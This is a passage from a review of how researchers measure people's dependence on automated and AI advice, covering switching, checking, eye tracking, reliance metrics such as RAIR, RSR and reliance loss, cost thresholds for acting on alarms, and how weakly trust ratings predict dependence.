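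Weight of advice also depends on what people think of their own ability. Suppose two users both believe that an aid's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. One thinks her own errors have a standard deviation of 2 points as well, and the other thinks hers have one of 4. If errors are unrelated and neither side leans high or low, the best weight for the advice is

(own standard deviation)² / [(own standard deviation)² + (aid's standard deviation)²]

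This gives 4/8 = 0.5 for the first user and 16/20 = 0.8 for the second. Both think equally well of the aid, but the second moves much further towards it. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows only how much people trust the aid relative to themselves.

### Switching the aid on and checking its advice

Some aids give advice only when the user wants it. In the X-ray study, participants could switch at any time between no help, a warning that the bag contained a weapon, and a frame around the suspicious object. Three of the 15 professionals with access to the aid left it off throughout, a clear sign that they did not want its help.

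For everyone else, the choice is harder to interpret. Chavaillaz and colleagues summarised it as each person's median level, but someone who used the frame for 51% of images and no help for 49% has the same median as someone who used it for all of them. The aid also started switched off and stayed at the last level chosen, so someone who never touched the control would look the same as someone who had rejected the aid. Kohn and colleagues describe evidence that operators prefer manual control and dislike switching between manual and automatic.

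Switching the system on shows that people are willing to see its advice, but they may want to see it only to dispute it. Handing the whole task to the machine, which Kohn and colleagues call delegation, is a stronger sign of dependence. When automation acts by itself, researchers can count how often people take over. A takeover suggests distrust, although people may also take over because something outside the system has changed.

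Checking means looking for evidence that the advice is correct before acting on it. Suppose a screener re-examines the scans of 36 of the 144 cleared bags. Her checking rate is 0.25, even if she agrees with every clearance. Checking rates therefore show doubts that do not appear in final decisions. But a person with nothing else to do may check out of boredom, and one with a long queue may skip checks that she thinks are necessary. Some experimenters add a penalty for checking, such as a 30-second delay. This makes each check better evidence of doubt, but it also lowers the rate, so researchers cannot sensibly compare checking rates from studies with different penalties.

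Researchers can also track where people look. A simple measure is the share of viewing time spent looking at the automation or at what it controls, so someone who looks there for 12 seconds in a minute scores 0.20. Researchers usually assume that people who trust automation feel less need to watch it. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of pilots who flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored its gauges. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks, which agrees with their own joystick results.

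Kohn and colleagues highly recommend eye tracking for tasks in which trust shows in people's behaviour, based mainly on studies that recorded how often and how long people looked at the automation. Some researchers have instead tried to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements, with inconsistent results. Kohn and colleagues also warn that a glance at the automation is informative only when trust matters, so researchers have to decide in advance which moments to count.

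With decision aids, where people look also matters. A screener looking at the X-ray image may be checking the advice, while one looking at the aid's message may be reading it to follow it. If the image and the message overlap on the screen, as when a red frame surrounds an object, the eye tracker cannot show which one the screener is looking at. Recording what people do after looking would help.

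Time is also an ambiguous measure of dependence. A quick decision to accept advice may indicate trust, and a slow one doubt. But people who depend heavily on automation may react slowly when it fails, because they are not prepared to take over. Kohn and colleagues treat these as separate measures, decision time and response time, and describe the evidence on response time as mixed. The combined accuracy of the person and the aid is an even less direct measure. It can be used to measure dependence only if the aid is always right, and even then a skilled person can score well while ignoring it.

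### When a chatbot answers in free text

A person may believe only part of a chatbot's reply when it runs to several paragraphs. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) simplified the measurement by using factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions after reading replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, links to sources or both. The researchers counted agreement whenever a participant chose the same answer as Theta.

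| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong, but its wrong answers were not necessarily more influential. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, and they did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's. If 40% of participants would have been right by themselves, 40% would have agreed with a correct answer and 60% with a wrong one even without Theta's influence. On that assumption, Theta's correct answers raised agreement by 27 percentage points and its wrong ones by 18.

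Comparisons down each column are safer because Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the types of reply to the questions, so people's prior beliefs should have been about the same in every row. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, while adding an explanation raised agreement with both. Agreement rates can therefore show that two designs affect people differently, even when they cannot show how much influence either has.

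Clicks on the sources are one measure of checking. Participants clicked on at least one link in about 26% of the replies that had them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked and 45 clicked every time sources were available. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people talked aloud over a video call while using ChatGPT, and the rate was 64%. They may have checked more because somebody was watching, or because they could ask questions and request sources themselves. A click doesn't show whether the person read the page, and a person who doesn't click may be in a hurry.

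Kim and colleagues also invited participants to write a follow-up question, without showing them a reply. In a sample of 200 questions, 61% were about related content, 28.5% were requests for sources or explanations and only 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement, with some questions counted in more than one group. A researcher who wants to use follow-up questions as a behavioural measure will therefore have to read them, because a count alone would not show which ones express doubt.

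Dependence is also difficult to measure in real conversations because the chatbot may change its answer. In the ChatGPT study, participants tried the same tasks again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts. Three answers went from wrong to right, and in two of these cases ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Whether those participants followed or rejected ChatGPT's advice depends on whether their answers are compared with its last answer or its first. Kim and colleagues used the first. Using the last would also be reasonable, but researchers have to choose before they score agreement.

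Kim and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to uses such as writing, where there is often no single answer to compare. If a chatbot suggests five changes to a letter to a customer and the user makes three, a researcher could record a dependence score of 0.60. That score would give a new comma the same weight as a new promise to the customer. Grouping the suggestions by importance would give a more useful score. Because two researchers might group them differently, they should do it separately and report how often they agree.

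## When is dependence appropriate, and how is it scored?

To judge whether dependence is appropriate, researchers have to compare the advice with the truth, because agreement rates and switch rates don't take into account whether the advice was right. Somebody who follows 90% of an aid's advice is probably doing well if the aid is right 98% of the time, but badly if it is right half the time and she could do better alone.

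### Two error rates

The simplest scores are the rates of over-dependence and under-dependence:

over-dependence rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-dependence rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Take the screener who acted on 42 of the baggage aid's 56 alarms and accepted 137 of its 144 clearances. His decisions might divide like this:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
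|---|---|---|
| Alarms acted on | 28 of 32 | 14 of 24 |
| Clearances accepted | 130 of 136 | 7 of 8 |
| All advice followed | 158 of 168 | 21 of 32 |

His over-dependence rate is 21/32, or 66%, and his under-dependence rate is 10/168, or 6%. Despite the high over-dependence rate, he makes the right decision on 169 bags, one more than the aid. Neither rate means much without the other, because anyone can reduce over-dependence to zero by rejecting all advice, or under-dependence to zero by accepting it all.

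Like the agreement rate, both rates include decisions the screener might have made without an aid. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it matters ethically whether wrong advice caused someone's mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

### Two ratios for disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a two-step workflow and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also leaves out cases where the first answer matches the advice. Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios:

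relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Here is a user who disagrees with an aid 50 times in a two-choice task, where one of them must be right.

| | Aid right, first answer wrong | Aid wrong, first answer right |
|---|---|---|
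| Disagreements | 35 | 15 |
| Switched to the advice | 17 | 3 |
| Kept the first answer | 18 | 12 |
| Ratio | RAIR = 17/35 = 0.49 | RSR = 12/15 = 0.80 |

She switched in 20 of the 50 cases, or 40%. If she had chosen those 20 at random, her expected RAIR would have been 0.40 and her expected RSR 0.60. The two ratios of someone who switches at random add up to about 1, however often they switch. Hers add up to 1.29, so she had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

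In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was wrong about half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time on average (RAIR), and people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (RSR). People therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people seem to have kept their first answers mainly because they rarely changed any answer.

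Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance in ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so people would have done better by always switching than they did with their actual choices, which were right about 52% of the time.

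Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d′*) from a general leaning towards or against advice (*c*):

*d′* = z(share of right advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right advice adopted) + z(share of wrong advice adopted)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a *d′* of 0, and someone with a positive *c* leans towards rejecting advice. The formulas assume that how convincing advice seems follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong advice. The values below are rough because they come from group averages.

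| | RAIR | RSR | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with 50 disagreements | 48.6% | 80.0% | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, advice with explanations | 38.9% | 69.5% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The explanations in the hotel experiment highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. RAIR rose by 9 points and RSR fell by only 2, which Schemmer and colleagues see as evidence that the explanations did more than increase switching. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice grew by about 7 points, and the standard error of that change, calculated from their reported tests, is about 6 points if the two ratios vary independently.

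In other experiments, explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led to a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A researcher who reported only one of these ratios could have called the examples a success or a failure, depending on which ratio they chose.

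A single combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling the two apart. If an aid is right 80% of the time and people start accepting both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, the combined score rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, even if they are no better at judging the advice.

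Like the switch rate, the two ratios can rest on very few cases, only about four per person for each ratio in the hotel experiment. They also leave out cases where the aid agrees with a wrong first answer, although its agreement may have stopped the person from reconsidering. When there are more than two possible answers, they also leave out cases where the person and the aid disagree and are both wrong.

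### When is an alarm worth acting on?

The scores so far treat all errors as equally bad, but a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is true, C_miss the cost of ignoring a real item and C_FA the cost of a needless response. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, while responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA. A rational user responds when ignoring would cost more:

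*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_FA

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless search, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. The baggage aid's alarms are right 57% of the time, so a screener with no other information should act on every one. If a needless search counts as one unit of harm, acting on every alarm causes 24 units through its 24 false alarms, whereas ignoring them all would cause 320 through 32 missed items. Yet the screener who acts on every alarm would have an over-dependence rate of 100% for alarms, the worst possible score.

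The same rule applies to the bags the aid clears. Of these, 8 in 144 (5.6%) contain a banned item, which is below 9%, so the screener should let them through. But if a miss were more than 17 times as bad as a search, she should open the cleared bags as well, and the aid's advice would not affect what she did. When banned items are rarer, it can be better to ignore the alarms. In the earlier example with 100 banned items among 10,000 bags, only 5% of alarms were right, so the screener should ignore them all if a miss is ten times as bad as a search.

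Doctors have long used this reasoning to decide when to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the benefit of treating a sick person and the harm of treating a healthy one. The formula also works in reverse, from a person's threshold to how they weigh the two possible errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must think a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A screener's choices could reveal how she weighs misses against false alarms in the same way, if she knows how often the alarms are right. Without knowing how bad each error is, a researcher cannot say whether a screener who ignores weak alarms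 is under-dependent or sensible.

Most users also have evidence of their own. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe how to combine the two. The user should adjust how much evidence she needs before acting, according to whether the aid has raised an alarm. She should act if what she sees is at least this many times as likely with a real item as without one:

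[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (C_FA / C_miss)

With a cost ratio of ten to one, the baggage aid's figures give these thresholds:

| What the aid shows | Chance of a banned item | Evidence needed to open the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | 20% | 0.4 |
| Alarm | 57% | 0.075 |
| Clearance | 5.6% | 1.7 |

After an alarm, the screener should leave the bag closed only if what she sees is more than 13 times as likely with a harmless bag as with one containing a banned item. After a clearance, she should open the bag if what she sees is at least 1.7 times as likely with a banned item as without one. These thresholds assume that her errors are unrelated to the aid's. A skilled screener can therefore sometimes do better than acting on every alarm, even when that is the best rule for someone with no other information.

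### Good decisions that turn out badly

A user who follows the best possible rule for accepting advice will still accept some wrong advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. They imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and has an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's advice when she is unsure is a sensible choice, but under outcome grading it counts as over-dependence whenever the AI is wrong.

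Chance can produce the same problem. Two loan applications may be identical, with the AI predicting that neither applicant will default. If one applicant later defaults and the other repays, an outcome-based score counts accepting the advice as wrong in the first case and right in the second, although the lender had no way to tell the applications apart.

People with perfect outcome-based scores can also differ widely in performance. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise exactly when it is right. Both accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so neither is over- or under-dependent, but Avery ends up right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

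Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, but it is harder to score because researchers must decide what the person could have known. Past accuracy alone might justify following an aid every time, but an experienced photographer who knows that automatic exposure often fails in snow has good reason to override it in those conditions.

### Separating too much or too little dependence from poor discrimination

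Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, score strategies by comparing people with an ideal user who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the advice. The ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the better one.

Of the same 50 disagreements, 30 concern tidy bags, where the aid is right in 27 cases, and 20 concern cluttered bags, where it is right in only 8. This example treats every right decision as equally valuable.

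| Strategy | Right decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 15 |
| Always follow the aid | 35 |
| Follow the aid on tidy bags only | 39 |
| Follow the aid on 20 of the tidy bags only | 31 |
| What the user did | 29 |

The best use of the available information gives 39 right decisions, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. It requires 30 switches, but the user made only 20. With the best choice of 20 switches, she would have made 31 right decisions. She therefore lost 8 right decisions by switching too seldom (39 − 31), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 2 by switching on the wrong bags (31 − 29), which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the most that a person and an aid could gain by working together instead of always using the better of the two, which here is 39 − 35 = 4. The scores are 2.0 for reliance loss and 0.5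 for discrimination loss.

The user's RSR of 0.80 looked better than her RAIR of 0.49, but neither score shows that she would have made six more correct decisions by always following the aid. The loss figures suggest that persuading her to follow the aid more often could help a lot, whereas switching equally often but choosing better when to do so would gain only 2 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, interventions that reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

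Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had not improved results because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

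Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews gave participants almost no chance to outperform the AI, which was so much better than they were that even an ideal user would have gained little from their own first answers. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave a first answer before seeing the advice came closer to the ideal level of dependence than those who saw the advice immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

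The weak point of the method is the rational benchmark, because researchers rarely know how likely an answer was to be right in a particular case. When every case is different, as with written reviews, Guo and colleagues can calculate an upper limit by assuming the ideal user knew the observed outcomes in advance. In the example above, this would raise the benchmark from 39 to 50, since either the user or the aid is always right. Their main results use this upper limit, so some of the losses they attribute to people may come from errors that nobody could have spotted. As a check, they also grouped similar cases and reached the same conclusions, which supports the overall pattern more than the exact size of the losses.

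The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the aid's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people can choose a value between the two. A high discrimination loss also does not show whether people misjudged the aid or themselves.

### Three views in 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that scored appropriate reliance from behaviour, and selected 22 of 729 results. They found three competing views. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice and the final decision with the truth. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which concerns whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The same behaviour can receive quite different labels under the three views.

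| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

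Most researchers want people to drop a wrong answer for right advice, but under the dominance view, doing so is a kind of over-reliance. The term "over-reliance" could easily mean different things across these studies.

The studies also report different scores. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Five reported accuracy on initial disagreements, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses alongside RAIR and RSR. This accuracy is 29/50, or 58%, for the user with 50 disagreements. The shortage of under-reliance scores matters because a warning that simply made people reject more advice would look like an improvement in a study that measured only over-reliance.

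Raees and Papangelis argue for common definitions and metrics so that researchers can compare results. They found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance had positive effects in 7 studies, negative effects in 5 and no clear effect in 6. Differences in scoring may explain some of this disagreement. Researchers could start by publishing, for every two-step experiment, the number of cases in each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

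Even with common metrics, not all the results would be comparable. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and how well they recognise bad advice may be a poor guide to how well doctors or screeners do. Most of the metrics also assume that each case has a known right answer and that users can only accept or reject the advice. As Raees and Papangelis point out, neither assumption can be relied on with generative AI, and researchers have barely begun to work out what appropriate reliance on it would mean.

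## How strongly do trust ratings predict dependence?

Published correlations between trust ratings and dependence range from −0.23 to 0.71. If ratings predicted dependence well, they would save researchers a lot of work, because asking people how much they trust an aid takes a minute or two, while measuring dependence requires setting up a task and recording what people do with each piece of advice. Some researchers make the reverse inference, from dependence to trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* treats reliance as a "behavioral proxy measure for trust", while noting that the strength of the relationship varies widely.

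### Six operators and a milk plant

Both extremes come from simulated pasteurisation plants, where operators could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a dissertation that reviews this research, lists the correlations between operators' trust ratings and their use of the controllers. The last column below shows roughly which true correlations are compatible with each result.

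| Experiment | Operators | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray (1992) | 18 | −0.23 (also −0.18 and −0.17) | −0.63 to 0.27 |
| Muir and Moray (1996) | 6 | −0.16 | −0.86 to 0.75 |
| Muir and Moray (1996) | 6 | 0.71 | −0.24 to 0.97 |

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports a "high positive correlation" between trust and use. This description fits one of the paper's two results, a correlation of 0.71, but not the other, −0.16. The study had six operators, so almost any true correlation could have produced either result.

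Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the milk plant task with two new groups. Trust correlated with time spent in automatic mode at 0.31 in one group and 0.09 in the other. The p-value for the 0.31 is below 0.001, but it was calculated as if the 324 runs of the plant came from 324 different people, when nine people did 36 runs each. Three of the nine always used manual control and another three always used automatic mode, so their use could not change with their trust. The 0.31 therefore comes largely from differences between the nine people, and a correlation of that size among nine people could easily be chance.

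### Twenty-five correlations

Patton searched Google Scholar and the main human factors journal and conference for studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence from behaviour. Automation use and agreement with the advice both counted as dependence, but the accuracy of people's decisions did not. The 25 correlations Patton found averaged 0.15, which means trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence.

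Patton describes the 0.15 as a weighted average, and gives 0.13 in the discussion. The simple average of the 25 entries is 0.145, and weighting them by number of participants gives 0.165. These differences are small. A bigger problem is that many of the entries come from the same people. Lee and Moray's 18 operators appear three times, and one group of 98 people appears four times. A paper by Chien and colleagues contributes two correlations from 360 people and three from groups of 120, who may well be the same 360 people divided into thirds. If we average the correlations within each apparent group, so that each group counts only once, the mean rises to about 0.2, which is still low.

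The average combines several kinds of behaviour, though:

| Behaviour, as Patton labels it | Correlations | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Reliance | 9 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Use | 6 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.71 |

All nine correlations with reliance are positive. Two papers in the table, by Davenport and Bustamante and by Huegli and colleagues, report correlations with both reliance and compliance. In both, people who trusted the aid more were slightly more likely to accept its silence but slightly less likely to act on its alarms. The average for reliance may be slightly too high compared with the others. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) reported a significant correlation of 0.31 between trust and reliance but gave no figure for compliance, where the correlation was not significant. If other researchers do the same, the published correlations will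 be higher on average than the ones they found.

The correlations also vary widely between studies. One, from 98 people, is −0.22 and another, from 120, is 0.44, a gap that sampling error alone would almost never produce. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher will find with a particular aid. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also describes the average correlation across people as quite low.

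Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This average comes from just three correlations. Two (−0.25 and −0.27) come from the same 35 people, and neither is statistically significant with a group that size. The third (−0.41) comes from six of Muir and Moray's operators. Patton left out a fourth study, in which 45 people could click for more information before accepting advice, arguing that clicking takes more effort than glancing. Its correlation was +0.35, and including it weakens the average to −0.14. The idea may still be right, but these studies provide very little evidence for it.

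### A larger study of AI advice

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of tiny samples in *Not All Trust is the Same*, an online study completed by 298 people. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each saw the records of 15 second-year students, with their grades, exams, family background and debts, and decided whether each student was on track to graduate or in danger of dropping out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%). About half the participants saw the prediction immediately (the one-step workflow), while the others used the two-step workflow. Within each workflow, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

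Participants did not learn which decisions were right until the end. After the last case, they filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust scale, which kept the items on reliability, technical competence and faith.

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 0.63 | |
| Agreement rate | 73.3% | 12.5 points | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) |
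| Switch rate (146 two-step users) | 34.7% | 26.3 points | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.39) |

Trust was as closely related to the switch rate as to agreement, even though the switch rate leaves out cases where a participant's first answer already matched the AI's. This helps to rule out the possibility that trust and agreement were linked only because participants who happened to think like the AI trusted it for confirming their opinions, without being influenced by it.

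The agreement and switch rates correlated at 0.70, partly because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement.

The two-step workflow, which made people commit to an answer first, increased over-dependence. Some earlier studies had suggested that it would protect people from bad advice. The odds of following wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step workflow, so if one-step users had followed it half the time, two-step users would have followed it about 61% of the time. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. However, the study included only four wrong predictions, so the effect might not appear with other cases.

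Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct constructs. They note that researchers usually want a correlation above 0.7, or sometimes 0.5, before accepting that two scales measure the same thing, and 0.25 is well below both. I think this argument needs more care than it usually gets, because 15 decisions measure a person's dependence only very roughly.

### What 15 decisions can show

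Suppose all 298 people had exactly the same tendency to agree with the AI, 73.3% of the time. Over 15 cases, some would still have agreed 9 times and others 13, just as people who toss the same coin get different numbers of heads. If every case is equally easy to agree with, the standard deviation that chance alone produces is

√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15) = 0.114

Spillner and colleagues observed 0.125, which is barely more. Squaring the two figures gives the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences between people, known as the measurement reliability of the score:

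1 − 0.114² / 0.125² = 0.17

So about five sixths of the variation in agreement may be luck, which a trust questionnaire cannot predict. Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(measurement reliability of trust × measurement reliability of dependence)

If the trust questionnaire has a measurement reliability of 0.9, a plausible but assumed figure, the true correlation would be

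0.25 / √(0.9 × 0.17) = 0.65 (using unrounded figures)

This is only an illustration, and it relies heavily on the assumption that people were equally likely to agree with the AI on every case. They probably weren't, since some students' records must have pointed clearly to one outcome. Suppose people agreed with the AI about 93% of the time on half the cases and 53% on the other half. The average is still 73%, but chance now produces less variation because nearly everyone agrees on the easy half.

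| | Equally easy cases | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from chance alone | 0.114 | 0.102 |
| Measurement reliability of the agreement rate | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Correlation to expect if trust and dependence were perfectly related | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Correlation to expect with 60 cases | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Correlation to expect with 150 cases | 0.50 | 0.39 |

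The fourth row weakens the argument that trust and reliance must be distinct because they correlate at only 0.25. Under either assumption, the study's expected correlation would be below 0.7 even if trust and dependence were perfectly correlated. The corrected correlations are still well below 1, so trust and reliance may well be distinct, but the low observed correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

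The corrected figures are very uncertain. With 298 people, the standard deviation of agreement could easily have been 0.135 instead of 0.125, and the corrected correlation for equally easy cases would then be 0.49. At 0.115, the formula would give an impossible correlation above 2. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated and that one decision does not affect the next. The second assumption would fail if, for example, someone accepted three of the AI's suggestions in a row and then resolved to reject the next one.

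The switch rate provides a rough check. The reported averages imply that each two-step user disagreed with the AI in about six cases. Applying the same method to those cases gives a corrected correlation of about 0.4.

The last two rows of the table suggest that giving people more cases would be a better test. If the correlation rose towards 0.5 over 150 cases, much of the weakness in the original result would have come from measurement error. But for a manager who has only a trust survey and 15 decisions per person, the correlation is still 0.25. The correction estimates how closely the underlying tendencies are related, but it does not improve the forecast for any individual.

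Measurement error probably also shrank many of the correlations in Patton's table, by amounts that depend on how many decisions each study recorded. It cannot explain the negative correlations, because random error moves a correlation towards zero without changing its sign, except by chance in small samples.

### A study that found more than 0.6

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found a much closer relationship. Students steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters with another vessel while an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. In the second of two experiments, half the students also saw how confident Caskade was in each recommendation. Trust correlated with following the advice at 0.59 among students who saw this confidence information and 0.67 among those who didn't.

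| | Spillner and colleagues | Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People with trust ratings | 298 | 42 |
| Cases per person | 15 | 40, of which 32 called for a turn |
| Aid correct | 73% | 80% |
| Feedback | None until the end | A score after every case |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.59 and 0.67 |

The experiment had 56 participants, but the test comparing the two groups' trust ratings implies that only 42 of them rated their trust. If those 42 were split evenly between the groups, the combined correlation is about 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.79. This interval does not overlap with Spillner and colleagues' interval, so the two studies probably differ for some reason other than chance.

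The larger number of cases explains only a little of the difference. On the assumptions in the earlier table, 32 to 40 cases instead of 15 would raise Spillner and colleagues' correlation only to about 0.35. Feedback may explain more. The students in Pharmer and colleagues' study could see the results of following Caskade, and those who followed it more often kept their ships further from danger. These good results may have led them to trust it.

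The questionnaire may also have strengthened the link between trust ratings and dependence. It asked students whether they trusted the system "to give accurate advice", and then whether they had followed that advice. Students who remembered following it may have given a trust rating to match.

Both studies measured trust only after the last decision, so neither shows that trust ratings can forecast later dependence. To test that, researchers have to measure trust before participants make their decisions.

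Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment found a correlation of 0.45. It had 72 participants, but the trust results probably rest on about 30 or fewer, because the paper reports a correlation of 0.36 between trust and the students' scores as non-significant. With 72 people, that correlation would be significant. Patton's table includes the 0.45 with a sample of 72, taken from an earlier report of the same experiment.

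These correlations are high by the standards of this research, but Pharmer and colleagues call them all relatively low because even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half the variation in behaviour unexplained.

### Differences between people and changes over time

Nearly all the correlations so far compare people with each other, showing whether those who trust an aid most also depend on it most. A designer may instead want to know whether a person whose trust falls will start to use the aid less. The two relationships can be completely different, as these invented figures for three operators show. Each cell gives a trust rating out of 100, followed by the percentage of the day that the operator used the automation.

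| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30, 50% | 40, 60% | 50, 70% | 40, 60% |
| Ben | 40, 30% | 50, 40% | 60, 50% | 50, 40% |
| Carla | 50, 50% | 60, 60% | 70, 70% | 60, 60% |

Each operator's use of the automation rises linearly with trust, so the correlation within each person is +1. But the correlation between the three operators' average trust and average use is zero, because Ben uses the automation less than the others at any given level of trust. Pooling all nine pairs of figures gives a correlation of 0.46, which describes neither relationship. Jieun Lee's correlations of 0.31 and 0.09 also come from pooled data.

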